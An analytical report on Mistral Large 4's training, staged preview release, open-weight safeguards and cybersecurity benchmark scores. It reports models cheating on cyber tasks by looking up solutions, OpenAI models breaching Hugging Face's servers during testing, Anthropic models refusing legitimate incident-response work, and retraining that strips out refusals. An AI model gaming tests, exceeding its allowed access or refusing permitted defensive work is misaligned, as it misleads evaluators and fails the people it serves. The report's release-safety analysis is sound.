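Unsloth's instructions for running the model set the reasoning level through an option in the template that formats each request, so the model receives the level as part of its input. It learned in training how much to write at each level. A company can change the level between requests, for example using low to sort incoming emails and high to find a bug.

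The low setting replaced an earlier one called "None", so customers may no longer be able to turn reasoning off. Anyone who built a fast chatbot on the preview with reasoning off should check how quickly the October 29 version replies on low.

The settings also matter when comparing test results, because a score on high is a poor guide to how the model performs on low. Mistral recommends a temperature of 1.0 for all three settings, so the software samples each token according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Even at one setting, the model can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

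## How the model was trained

Mistral first pretrained Large 4 to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which was by far the largest stage of training. Post-training then turned the model into an assistant that follows instructions, uses tools and reasons before it answers. Mistral opened the preview on October 6, partway through post-training, and continued with reinforcement learning before releasing the weights on October 29. The company has described its hardware and reinforcement learning software in some detail but has published very little about its training data.

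### Pretraining from scratch

Before pretraining, a model's parameters are random numbers and its output is gibberish. The training software feeds it part of a sentence, such as "The tenant shall pay the", and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the next token is "rent" and the model gave it only 2%, the software calculates how each parameter affected that probability and adjusts each one slightly to raise it. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages, because they all help it predict the next token.

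"From scratch" means that Mistral started with random parameters, not those of an existing model. Mistral does not always do this. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Ministral 3 8B, a small model from December 2025, lists the older Mistral Small 3.1 as a model that Ministral depends on. A model trained from scratch can still learn from text that other models wrote, so the phrase does not rule out the kind of influence that DeepSeek's output may have had on Portugal's Amália.

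Mistral says it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. Franzen reported 4,000 GPUs, probably the same figure rounded up, and a training time of about two months. Deutscher pointed out that Mistral's announcement did not include the training time.

The product name makes the number of GPUs ambiguous. A Grace Blackwell unit combines one ordinary processor (Grace) with two GPUs (Blackwell), and Deutscher took the 3,800 to be complete units, which would mean 7,600 GPUs. But 3,800 GPUs is more likely, because Mistral wrote "GPUs" on both October 6 and October 21, and Franzen's figure also refers to GPUs. That many would fill about 53 of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

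Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 of Nvidia's older H200 GPUs. A Blackwell GPU can do about two and a half times as many operations per second at the same precision, so the cluster for Large 4 was roughly three times as powerful.

Mistral does not name the sites in its announcements. On October 6 it called them its "own" data centres. On October 21, in *Mistral Advances AI for Engineering with NVIDIA*, it called them "Mistral-operated", which would also describe machines it runs in a rented building.

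### The training data

Mistral says a significant share of the training data was multilingual and covered more than 160 languages, including all 24 official languages of the EU. The number of languages is a poor guide to how well the model handles each one, because a language counts toward the total whether the dataset contains a trillion tokens of it, as it might for English, or a few million, as it might for Maltese. Mistral has not published each language's share of the data.

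Mistral has not published the datasets either. On its help site, it says it keeps datasets and "training logic" private to protect its intellectual property and maintain the quality of its models. The December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, found no information on how Mistral acquires data, including whether it crawls the web, buys licences, pays people to write, or reuses data from its own products.

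A publisher therefore cannot find out whether Mistral used its archive, and a customer cannot check whether text from Mistral's products went into the model. Large 4 sometimes cited Chinese law when Mendès France asked it about Tiananmen. Outsiders could test the weights for this behaviour, but they could not look up the texts that caused it.

### Two estimates of the computation

Mistral has not published how many operations the training took. The figure matters partly because EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Outsiders can estimate the figure from the hardware or the amount of data.

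The hardware estimate multiplies the number of GPUs by the length of the run and the speed of each GPU. Sixty days is 5.18 million seconds. If each GPU sustained between 0.5 and 1.5 quadrillion operations per second (a quadrillion is 10¹⁵), the totals are:

3,800 × 5.18 million × 0.5 quadrillion ≈ 1 × 10²⁵

3,800 × 5.18 million × 1.5 quadrillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁵

The speed is an assumption, because GPUs spend part of any training run waiting for data from memory or from each other. A Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2.5 quadrillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. DeepSeek V3 provides a rough check, because DeepSeek published its GPU time and token count, which imply an average speed of about a third of its chips' 16-bit peak. A third of Blackwell's peak would be a little under 0.9 quadrillion operations per second, which gives Large 4 a total of about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations. If Deutscher's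 reading of the hardware is right after all, every total here doubles.

The data estimate uses a standard rule of thumb. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, three times as many as running the model, because calculating the adjustments costs roughly twice as much as producing the prediction. With 49 billion active parameters, each training token costs 294 billion operations, and the total depends on how many tokens Mistral used:

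| Training tokens (assumed) | Estimated operations |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 28.5 trillion | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 34 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 trillion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it trained Large 4 on, so the second row uses the figure Z.ai published for GLM-5. With that much data, Large 4 would fall just short of 10²⁵. With the alternative count of 52 billion active parameters, it would pass 10²⁵ at 32 trillion tokens instead of 34 trillion.

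The two estimates overlap, but the top of the hardware estimate seems too high. At 294 billion operations per token, the hardware estimate implies between 34 and 100 trillion tokens, and 100 trillion would be more than three times what Z.ai used for GLM-5. Either the GPUs ran well below the top of the assumed range, or the two months included restarts, experiments and some reinforcement learning. The rule of thumb also ignores the comparisons in attention, which add up on long documents. A total between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵ operations fits the evidence best, though slightly under 10²⁵ is possible.

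### Comparison with other models

By the same rule of thumb, GLM-5's base training took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, based on Z.ai's published figures of 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens. Large 4 probably took more, perhaps two or three times as many. Z.ai's later versions of GLM-5 added more training.

Some Chinese laboratories now use larger clusters than Mistral's. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for M4, a three-trillion-parameter model, on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips. That is more than two and a half times as many as Mistral used, although the chips may differ in speed.

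Mistral presents its small cluster as a sign of efficiency. Franzen cautions that exact comparisons are difficult because competitors do not publish complete, comparable figures for training computation. Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compares funding instead, contrasting the roughly $6 billion that Mistral has raised in three years with the "hundreds of billions" that other labs raised for "equivalent capabilities" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*).

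That comparison is weak because Large 4 is well behind the best closed models on popular coding tests, as Deutscher noted at the preview, and because fundraising covers much more than one training run. Two months on 3,800 GPUs comes to about 5.5 million GPU-hours, or $22 million at an assumed rental price of $4 an hour. Mistral and its competitors each spend far more than that on salaries, failed experiments and the servers that answer customers' requests.

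### Reinforcement learning before the preview

Post-training often begins with examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Mistral has not disclosed what examples it used for Large 4, or who or what wrote them. More is publicly known about the reinforcement learning, mostly from Deutscher's account of the preview.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a payroll program. The training software opens a sandbox, an isolated environment where the model can read the files, edit them and run the program. When the model finishes its attempt, called a rollout, a set of tests checks whether the program now calculates wages correctly.

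In a common method, the model tries the same task several times, and the training software compares each score with the average. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. The passing attempts are 0.75 above it and the failures 0.25 below. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. Mistral has not published the formula it used for Large 4, but it would need some comparison of this kind.

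Mistral's software can run tens of thousands of rollouts in parallel, Deutscher reported, and combines sandboxes, a search engine and tests as modular components. The rollouts for Large 4 produced 33 billion tokens a day, just under half of which went into training. Deutscher does not explain what happened to the rest, but some waste is normal. If all eight attempts at the payroll bug pass, or all eight fail, none is better than the average and the model has nothing to learn from them. Sandboxes also break. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a model that creates a million files and runs its sandbox out of memory.

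A rollout may take a minute, or hours if it involves a large program. If the training software had to wait for every rollout to finish, most of the GPUs would sit idle until the slowest rollout was done. Mistral therefore generated rollouts and trained on them asynchronously, so that a delay in one process did not hold up the other. SemiAnalysis describes such a system as a queue, with one group of machines adding finished rollouts and another removing them to train on. However, the model keeps changing during a long rollout. By the time that rollout is used for training, it shows how a slightly older version behaved, and training on very old rollouts can make the model worse.

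Reinforcement learning on 33 billion tokens a day takes little computation compared with pretraining. Generating the tokens takes about 3 × 10²¹ operations, and training on half of them takes about 5 × 10²¹. At the midpoint of the hardware estimate, the pretraining cluster did that many operations in total in 40 minutes. Reinforcement learning must have taken a much larger share of GPU time than of operations, because generating text one token at a time uses GPUs inefficiently and many rollouts have to wait for a program to run. Still, reinforcement learning on this scale hardly affects whether Large 4 passed 10²⁵ operations.

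### Forge

Mistral sells access to the same kind of training system under the name Forge. According to Mistral, Large 4 uses the same environment for training, customisation and reinforcement learning that customers get through Forge. (MiniMax also calls its reinforcement learning software Forge, but the two are unrelated.)

An insurer could use such an environment to train a model on its own work. It might take several thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, have the model assess each one, and reward the assessments that match. The resulting model would suit the insurer's policies, and few outside companies would have the documents to train one like it.

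The shared environment gives customers some reassurance that the tools work at the scale of a trillion parameters. They still cannot use it to reproduce Large 4, because Mistral does not share its datasets or training logic, and few customers have thousands of GPUs.

Mistral also says it worked closely with companies in finance, manufacturing, pharmaceuticals, shipping and other industries "to train ML4", but does not specify what they contributed. They may have supplied realistic tasks, experts to judge the answers, or documents. The difference would matter to a bank that wants to know whether a competitor's working methods shaped the model.

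### Three more weeks in October

Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that customer feedback guided the training that continued after October 6. The governments and companies that tested the model early, which Mistral has not named, asked for more control over how much it reasons. Mistral responded by adding the low and medium reasoning settings and making the high setting 50% more efficient.

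"50% more efficient" could mean that the model uses half as many tokens for the same work, or that it does 50% more work per token, which would cut token use by a third. Mistral reports that the model used 30% fewer output tokens than the preview on Terminal-Bench 4.0, so the smaller reduction seems more realistic, at least for coding. Developers often reduce token use by subtracting a little from an attempt's score for each token, so that a short correct solution scores higher than a long one. Mistral has not confirmed that it did this.

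"Feedback" is just as vague. It could mean comments from customers, or failed requests that Mistral turned into new training tasks. If the October rollouts continued at 33 billion tokens a day, the model produced about 700 billion tokens in the three weeks and trained on a little over 300 billion. Those training tokens would equal around 1% of a pretraining dataset of 34 trillion tokens, yet the model's Terminal-Bench 4.0 score rose 13 percentage points.

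Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told the press that the gains showed "no signs of saturation", and Mistral added that they "continue to accelerate". The published comparison covers only the preview and the October 29 version, which can show that the model improved but not whether the improvement was speeding up or slowing down. Scores from several dates in October would show this, and Mistral probably has them, since developers normally test a model throughout training.

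### Data centres that exist and data centres on paper

Mistral already has the cluster that trained Large 4, and it served the public preview from the same infrastructure. A 72-GPU rack of this type draws about 130 kilowatts, so 53 racks would need around 7 megawatts, or perhaps 8 with cooling. This estimate covers only the training cluster.

Mistral aims to have up to 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027, enough for about 25 clusters of that size. On August 11, it announced a target of up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, enough for about 125. Much of this capacity would go to customers rather than to training Mistral's next models.

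To help pay for it, Mistral is selling capacity in advance through what it calls European Compute Units. A company commits money now and can later spend its units on any of Mistral's computing products. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, names the first five buyers:

- ASML, the Dutch chip-equipment maker
- Amadeus, a Spanish travel technology company
- Capgemini, a French consultancy
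- Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution
- CMA CGM, a French shipping group

The buyers commit for around five years and cannot leave early. Mistral can show these contracts to lenders, while the buyers take the risk that the data centres open late or not at all.

Large companies normally sign such terms only if they expect to need the capacity, but two of the five had other reasons to sign. ASML led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so it has a stake in the company's success, and Stanciuc argues that an order from an investor is weaker evidence of market demand. Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, which has a political interest in a French AI industry.

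When the August plan came out, almost none of the gigawatt existed. On October 21, Mistral wrote that it was bringing more Nvidia-powered infrastructure online, but did not give the number of GPUs or megawatts.

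## From moderated preview to public weights

Mistral gave up control of Large 4 in stages. From October 6, 2026, the public could use the model only through Mistral's API, while a smaller group of testers used it with lighter moderation. Unsloth received the weights before Mistral released them to everyone on October 29. Until then, Mistral could still tighten a filter, close an account or switch off the preview.

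### A request through the public preview

Suppose a user of the preview asks for code that exploits a known flaw in a mail server. The request arrives with a key that identifies the user's account. Mistral's filters may check the request before it reaches the model. If it gets through, the model may answer or refuse. Mistral may also check the answer, and it can later search its records for signs of abuse and suspend the account.

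A filter and a refusal look different to the user. When one of Mistral's documented filters blocks a request, the request never reaches the model and the user's software gets a 403 error. A refusal is an ordinary answer, generated token by token, in which the model declines to help.

Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes the filters that customers can add to their own applications. A separate model scores each request from 0 to 1 in 11 categories, including violence, self-harm, crime and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. The customer sets a threshold for each category. If the threshold for sexual content is 0.1, for example, a request that scores 0.3 gets the error. These filters check only requests, so a customer who also wants to check answers has to send them to the scoring model separately.

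Mistral has a second model for this job, called Shieldstral. According to Mistral, it takes a text and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text promotes physical violence. It computes a raw score for "yes" (a) and another for "no" (b), and turns them into a single number:

safety score = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Raw scores of 2 for "yes" and 0 for "no" give about 0.88, a fairly confident yes. The operator writes the question, so it can add a rule, such as one about attack code, without retraining Shieldstral.

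Mistral does not appear to have documented which of these systems, if either, it used for the Large 4 preview. None of the 11 categories specifically covers computer security, so a filter against cyberattacks would have had to use the broad crime category or something extra. The preview announcement establishes only that the public got more moderation than the vetted testers.

Mistral's *Privacy Policy* (2025) allows the company to keep API requests and answers for 30 days to look for abuse. If a business processes personal data through the API, its contract with Mistral governs that data instead. Customers can ask for an exemption, under which Mistral keeps their data only as long as it needs to produce the answer. But Mistral's *Zero data retention* excludes models in public preview from this exemption, so even a bank that had one would probably have left a record when it tried Large 4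 during the preview.

Mistral's *Additional Terms* (2025) permit automated monitoring, and its *Usage Policy* (2025) lets the company suspend or close accounts and report users to the authorities. The 2025 policy does not mention hacking, but its ban on illegal activity covers breaking into other people's computers. A later version applied during the preview. ConductAtlas (2026), which archives companies' terms, has a version dated June 11, 2026.

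### Access with lighter moderation

Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were to use what Mistral called "the same model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes the whole preview as limited to select partners, but that is true only of this version, since Mistral's documentation labels the other a public preview.

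There is good reason to treat defenders differently, because a security team often has to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and a filter may not be able to distinguish that team from an attacker. Nolan gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but these refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

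Mistral has not explained what the "expanded" capabilities were. If the testers had the same model, with the same parameters, the public version already had the extra ability, but Mistral's filters or instructions blocked it. Anyone who downloads the weights would then get the ability without the filters. If Mistral instead gave the testers a variant trained to refuse fewer requests, it was not quite the same model.

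According to Maier, Mistral gives the less moderated version only to vetted partners and left it out of the October 29 release. That suggests the version is a variant of the model with fewer refusals, because moderation outside the model would not come with the weights anyway. It also suggests that Mistral still saw a reason to restrict the variant after October 29, but the restriction protects much less once the ordinary weights are public and other people can retrain them.

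### What the three weeks were for

Mistral used the time between the preview and the release of the weights to collect comments from developers, continue the reinforcement learning, and have the model red-teamed, meaning that testers acted as attackers and tried to make it misbehave. Franzen reported at the start of this period that Mistral also planned to tune the final version before publishing it.

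These purposes conflicted. The testers were probing a model that Mistral was still changing, and its coding scores show how much it changed. A weakness they found in the first week might have disappeared by the third, and a new one might have appeared. The published version cannot have existed for the full three weeks, and Mistral has not disclosed how many days outsiders tested it.

Mistral's privacy policy suggests how the comments could have entered the training. Under the 2025 text, Mistral does not train on requests sent through the paid API, but it can train on feedback that customers choose to submit, such as a thumbs-down, along with the request and answer the feedback refers to. Customers who reported bad answers may therefore have contributed to the October 29 version.

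Little is known about who took part in the red-teaming. Stanciuc notes that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. The October 29 announcement names some companies that evaluated the model, including the American consultancy Booz Allen. According to Mistral, Booz Allen found in its own source code analysis test that Large 4 detected about the same share of flaws as other leading cybersecurity models, at an attractive cost.

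That endorsement helps a customer decide whether to buy but is of little use to someone who wants to know what an attacker could do with the weights. A red-team report normally describes the attacks testers tried, how often they worked, and what the developer fixed or left alone. Mistral does not appear to have published anything of the kind, though it did report that the model had become slightly better at refusing malicious cyber requests since the preview.

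No state authority seems to have published an assessment either, and Mistral has not named the authorities that had access. They may have given Mistral their findings privately, which would be normal for a security agency. Outsiders can't tell how long each authority tested the model or whether any advised against the release.

On October 30, the German site KIberblick wrote that a detailed technical report was still to come. Such a report could fill some of these gaps, but it would come after the weights were public.

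### The release date

Mistral's announcement came on October 29, two days after the date given in the press but within the month the company had promised. Mistral does not seem to have explained the delay, which could have been for a last round of training, a safety fix or paperwork.

Sources differ on when the full model became available to download. The main file listing was reportedly still marked "upcoming", with an estimate of October 31. But Stanciuc wrote at 1 pm on October 29 that the new version was "now on Hugging Face". Nolan, writing later that day, also reported that the model was available there from October 29. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) appeared the same afternoon. The next day, KIberblick linked to the model's Hugging Face page and cited its description.

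October 29 is therefore very probably the first day the public could download the full weights. None of these articles describes a completed download, so a few files could have arrived later. The October 31 estimate was most likely a placeholder that no one had updated.

### What Mistral no longer controls

People who use Large 4 through Mistral's API are still subject to Mistral's controls. Those who run the weights themselves are subject to very few of them:

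| | Mistral's API | Weights on someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Filters outside the model | Chosen by Mistral | Chosen by the operator, who may use none |
| Trained refusals | Present | Present until someone retrains the model |
| Record of requests | Normally 30 days | Up to the operator |
| Banning a user | Mistral closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Correcting a fault | Mistral updates the model on its servers | Each operator has to install a new version |
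| Withdrawal | Mistral stops serving the model | Existing copies keep working |

The 2025 usage policy explicitly excludes Mistral's open-source models and anything customers run on their own infrastructure. Mistral keeps some influence over companies that want to sell access to Large 4, because they need its commercial licence. It may also know who downloaded the files, because its privacy policy allows it to collect the username and email address of people who download its models from Hugging Face. But Mistral can't tell from these details what someone does with a model, and that person can pass the files on.

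Mistral's 2025 terms also allow it to withdraw a model that it classifies as posing systemic risk under EU law, if it decides that the risk has become unacceptable. Withdrawal would end every customer's access through the API but would have almost no effect on weights that people had already downloaded. The full model is 1.05 terabytes, which takes about two hours and twenty minutes to download at one gigabit per second. If Mistral had found a serious problem on the morning of October 30 and deleted the files from Hugging Face, many people could already have had a complete copy.

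Mistral advertises this as an advantage. The US directive in June interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access" in this way. A hospital that relies on Large 4 has good reason to want that guarantee, but it also extends to criminals who rely on the model.

The model's trained refusals are the only Mistral safeguard included in the download, and further training can weaken them. Maier makes this point without testing Large 4, but good evidence from other models supports it. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers described a version that almost never refused after they deliberately retrained it. A 2023 study led by Xiangyu Qi at Princeton had already found that a small amount of further training could undo a model's refusals. Even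 harmless training data weakened them somewhat, so a company that trains Large 4 on its own documents could weaken its refusals by accident.

Large 4's size offers some protection, since retraining a trillion parameters takes expensive hardware and some skill, which most individuals lack. But once a single group has retrained the model, it can upload the altered version for others to use.

### Misuse in live traffic

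According to Maier, Mistral mentioned in its October 29 announcement that it had observed some cyber misuse in live traffic and was adjusting its guardrails in response.

That brief description of something important leaves out how many accounts were involved, what they were trying to do, whether they succeeded and whether Mistral banned them. "Live traffic" probably means traffic on the preview, since the announcement was about Large 4. The description does at least show that Mistral was monitoring what customers did.

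Anthropic publishes much more about such cases. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies of operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to scams. In each case, Anthropic stopped the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities and other companies. This depends on Anthropic seeing the requests. Mistral can see requests from its API customers and respond in the same way, but it can't see requests from people who run Large 4 on their own hardware.

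If Mistral was still adjusting its guardrails on October 29, the weights it published that day did not include the finished adjustment. If the guardrails are filters on Mistral's servers, the adjustment will never reach the downloaded copies. Mistral could train better refusals into a later version, but someone who wants to misuse the model would have no reason to install that version.

### Whether three weeks were enough

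A staged release lets a developer find problems while it can still act on them. Thousands of outside users will try things that a company's own testers did not think of. If they had discovered that Large 4 helped with something much more dangerous than Mistral expected, Mistral could have shut down the preview that afternoon and withheld the weights. The half-price offer probably helped by bringing in more traffic to learn from.

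The lighter moderation for defenders also gave security companies about three weeks to use the model's full cybersecurity abilities before ordinary attackers could. In that time, the companies could have found flaws in their customers' software and started to fix them. Mistral has not published a count of such fixes, and many organisations take longer than three weeks to install one.

How much a short preview can reveal depends on how often a problem occurs. There were 23 days between October 6 and October 29. If a certain kind of misuse turns up at random, once every T days on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in that time is:

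1 − e^(−23/T)

The preview has a 96% chance of catching misuse that occurs about once a week, but only a 23% chance if it occurs about once every three months and 6% if it occurs once a year. These figures assume that Mistral recognises every case, so the real chances are lower. A preview of this length is therefore likely to miss rare misuse, which may be the most harmful kind.

Serious attackers also had little reason to use the preview API, because Mistral had announced that it would release the weights within the month. Someone planning a major attack could wait three weeks and run the model privately, rather than use an API that recorded requests and linked them to an account. The misuse Mistral saw may have come mainly from careless or impatient people.

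A staged release can only prevent harm if the developer is prepared to stop. Mistral does not seem to have said publicly what test results would have led it to delay or cancel the release of the weights, and it had told customers, investors and the press when to expect them. It might well have stopped if the testers had found something alarming, but a company in that position is under pressure to treat a borderline finding as acceptable.

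The Large 4 preview was a real precaution compared with other open-weight releases in which the developer gave up control sooner. When Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on December 2, Mistral offered it the same day, so at least one other company was already running the model and choosing how to moderate it. If Z.ai had discovered a problem that week, it could not have withdrawn the model on its own. Mistral had also released the weights of its own Large 3 at launch, in December 2025.

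OpenAI's 2025 release of gpt-oss offers a more demanding comparison. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI retrained the model to find out what a capable attacker could do after removing its refusals. It tested the retrained model on biological and cybersecurity tasks and published the results. This is a better test for open weights than watching an API, because it examines the model as a determined attacker would use it. Mistral could have done the same with Large 4 in October, ideally on the final version after training had stopped. If it did, it has not published the results.

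## Cybersecurity ability and refusals

Mistral sells Large 4 to security teams and also lets the public download it, so the model needs to be good at finding flaws and unlikely to help attackers. Its published scores are strong on both counts, but two Chinese open models score higher on the main index of defensive work. Large 4's best result also looks better than it should because some of its strongest rivals refused to take part.

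### How the Cyber Index works

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models and publishes indices of their ability, speed and cost, launched its Cyber Index on September 25, eleven days before the preview. The index measures work that a company's own security staff might do with the source code in front of them. It combines three tests:

| Test | Supplier | What the model has to do |
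|---|---|---|
| CWE-Bench-AA | Collinear AI | Find a flaw in a described area of a real open-source project and patch it (120 tasks) |
| DeepsecBench-AA | Vercel | Find the flaws in application code that expert reviewers have confirmed |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA | Researchers at Berkeley | Find, reproduce and patch a memory bug in a C or C++ project (131 tasks) |

Collinear AI and Vercel keep their tasks private, so developers cannot train on them.

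CyberGym-E2E tests whether a model can find, demonstrate and fix a software flaw. For example, a program that opens image files might set aside space for a 100-character title but never check the title's length. A longer title would then overwrite neighbouring memory and may crash the program. The model has to find the missing check, produce a file that causes the crash, and change the code so that the crash stops while ordinary files still open. The crash proves that the flaw is real. An attacker would also need to build an exploit, an input that makes the program do what the attacker wants, but Artificial Analysis does not require models to do this.

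In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst considers CyberGym-E2E much closer to real security work than an earlier version of the test, though still limited in the programming languages and types of bug it covers. A bank whose software is mostly written in Java would therefore learn little from the test.

### Large 4's scores on the index

Mistral reported that the preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on the test of reproducing and patching a real flaw. This must be CyberGym-E2E. Mistral also placed the preview among the top five models on the whole index. It reported that the October 29 version scored 51% on the whole index, and a Mistral chart in Stanciuc's article shows that version scoring 79% on CyberGym-E2E.

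Mistral announced "massive improvements" in defensive cybersecurity between the two versions, but the CyberGym-E2E score shows no such improvement. It fell by three points, or about four tasks out of 131, which could easily be chance. The test conditions may also have changed, since LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) refers to revised tests from Artificial Analysis.

The summary at the top of Mistral's October 29 announcement has Large 4 leading open-weight models in defensive security. Further down, Mistral's own chart of the Cyber Index puts two Chinese open-weight models above it, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which comes from the phone maker Xiaomi. If the index is a plain average of its three tests, the published figures also give a rough average for the other two:

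| Model | Cyber Index | CyberGym-E2E | Other two tests, estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57% | 76% | 48% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 56% | 79% | 45% |
| Large 4, October 29 version | 51% | 79% | 37% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 50% | 74% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 | 36% | 29% | 40% |

(The same chart gives 41% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 34% for a model called Beam 1.0.)

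Mistral credits these figures to Artificial Analysis, whose description of the index contradicts the claim in the summary. The whole index measures defensive work, so a model that scores 51% does not lead one that scores 57%. Large 4 does share first place among these models on CyberGym-E2E. On October 6, Mistral had called the preview state-of-the-art among open models in cybersecurity, although on the index itself it claimed a wide lead only over open-weight models from outside China. LeMagIT concluded that the revised tests supported Mistral's cybersecurity claims. At most, they support the narrower claim about the index, not the broader claims in the two announcements.

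The estimates suggest that Large 4 matches the best open models on memory bugs but trails them by around ten points on the other tests, which focus more on web application flaws. They also suggest that Large 4 beats GLM-5.3 on the index only because GLM-5.3 did so badly on CyberGym-E2E. The 45-point gap between GLM-5.3 and its Flash version is hard to explain by skill. Refusals or a technical fault in the test could have caused it.

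### Cybench

According to Mistral, the preview also solved 93% of Cybench, or 37 of its 40 exercises from security competitions. In each exercise, a model proves that it has broken in by producing a short piece of hidden text called a flag. The Stanford AIMS Lab's sample tasks include one that supplies the source files of a website with a one-time-password login and another that involves rebuilding an encryption key from partial information. LLM Stats describes the usual measure as the unguided success rate, meaning that the model gets no hints about intermediate steps.

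Cybench was hard for the models of 2024, but it no longer distinguishes between strong models. LLM Stats lists a perfect score for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the harder exercises testers have introduced in response, such as reaching a restricted part of a network.

A pass doesn't always reflect skill, either. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) examined 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37% of passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Nothing suggests that Large 4 cheated more than other models, but the 93% is weak evidence that it is better than its rivals.

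### Why Claude and GPT scored near zero

Mistral says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra score near zero on the test where the preview scored 82%, because they refuse the task. A request to make a program crash looks much like the start of an attack. The customer's flaw goes unfixed whether the model declines or a filter on the provider's servers blocks the request.

A score on such a test is the product of two quantities:

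score = share of tasks attempted × success rate on those tasks

Here are three invented models on a test of 100 tasks:

| | Attempted | Solved | Score | Success rate on attempted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 50 | 45 | 45% | 90% |
| Model C | 2 | 2 | 2% | 100% |

Model A wins by a wide margin, but it may not be the most skilled. The last column isn't enough to identify the most skilled model, because Model B may have refused the 50 hardest tasks, which would inflate its success rate, and two tasks are far too few to judge Model C.

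There is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra resembles Model C. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke through in every completed run, as did its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Attacking a network is a different task from patching a C program, so these results do not show what GPT-6 Astra would score on CyberGym-E2E, but they do suggest that it has the necessary skill.

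Maier therefore calls the 82% partly a measure of refusal policy. The score is "the highest of any model" when the products are compared, but it doesn't prove that the model is the most skilled. A fair comparison of skill would run every model on the same tasks with its safeguards off, as AISI did, and would need the providers' cooperation. To compare products fairly, testers would leave the safeguards on and publish the refusals next to the score, as Artificial Analysis does by charting "safety blocks" separately from successes. The product comparison is more useful to a security team without special access, because the team can't use abilities that the safeguards block.

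### An outside test without source code

BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026) gives a much less favorable result. BB Arena runs each model against 100 private practice targets, which are websites and web services with real types of flaw. The model gets no source code or hints. Each target has four stages, from the first break to the completed attack, and counts as solved only if the model proves all four.

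In the results of November 25, Large 4 solved three targets and came 19th of 20 ranked models. (BB Arena lists it as "Mistral Large 4.0", probably the October 29 version given the date.) Some of the others:

| Model | Targets solved, of 100 | Stages proved, of 400 | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 178 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 168 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 12 | 117 | 0 |
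| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 115 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 8 | 102 | 0 |
| Large 4 | 3 | 80 | 0 |

Large 4 never refused, so its low score reflects skill alone. It often got partway in (80 stages to GLM-5.3's 115) but rarely finished. The open models rank in roughly the same order as on the Cyber Index, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro ahead of Large 4. The weakness on websites also fits the estimates above. Stanciuc reports that some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which agents probe the customer's own applications for ways in. They should compare it with other models before relying on it for this.

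BB Arena's ranking leaves out 11 model configurations that refused on more than ten targets, so Large 4 placed 19th only among configurations that refused less often. BB Arena also sells similar practice targets to AI developers as training material, and low scores help it sell them. Neither fact explains why Large 4 did worse than other models on the same targets.

The GLM rows show that GLM-5.3 and its Flash version solved the same number of targets and that neither refused. This makes a skill gap an even less likely explanation for the 45 points in the odd CyberGym-E2E result, and refusals look a little less likely too.

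### Testimony from partners

Mistral quotes a finding by the consultancy Booz Allen that Large 4 matches other leading models, but the finding covers only recall, the share of real flaws that a model finds. Two models that each find 60 of a program's 100 flaws have the same recall, but if one files 70 reports and the other 600, the second will waste weeks of a security team's time. For this reason, depthfirst wants tests to count false alarms. The quotation gives no figures for recall or false alarms.

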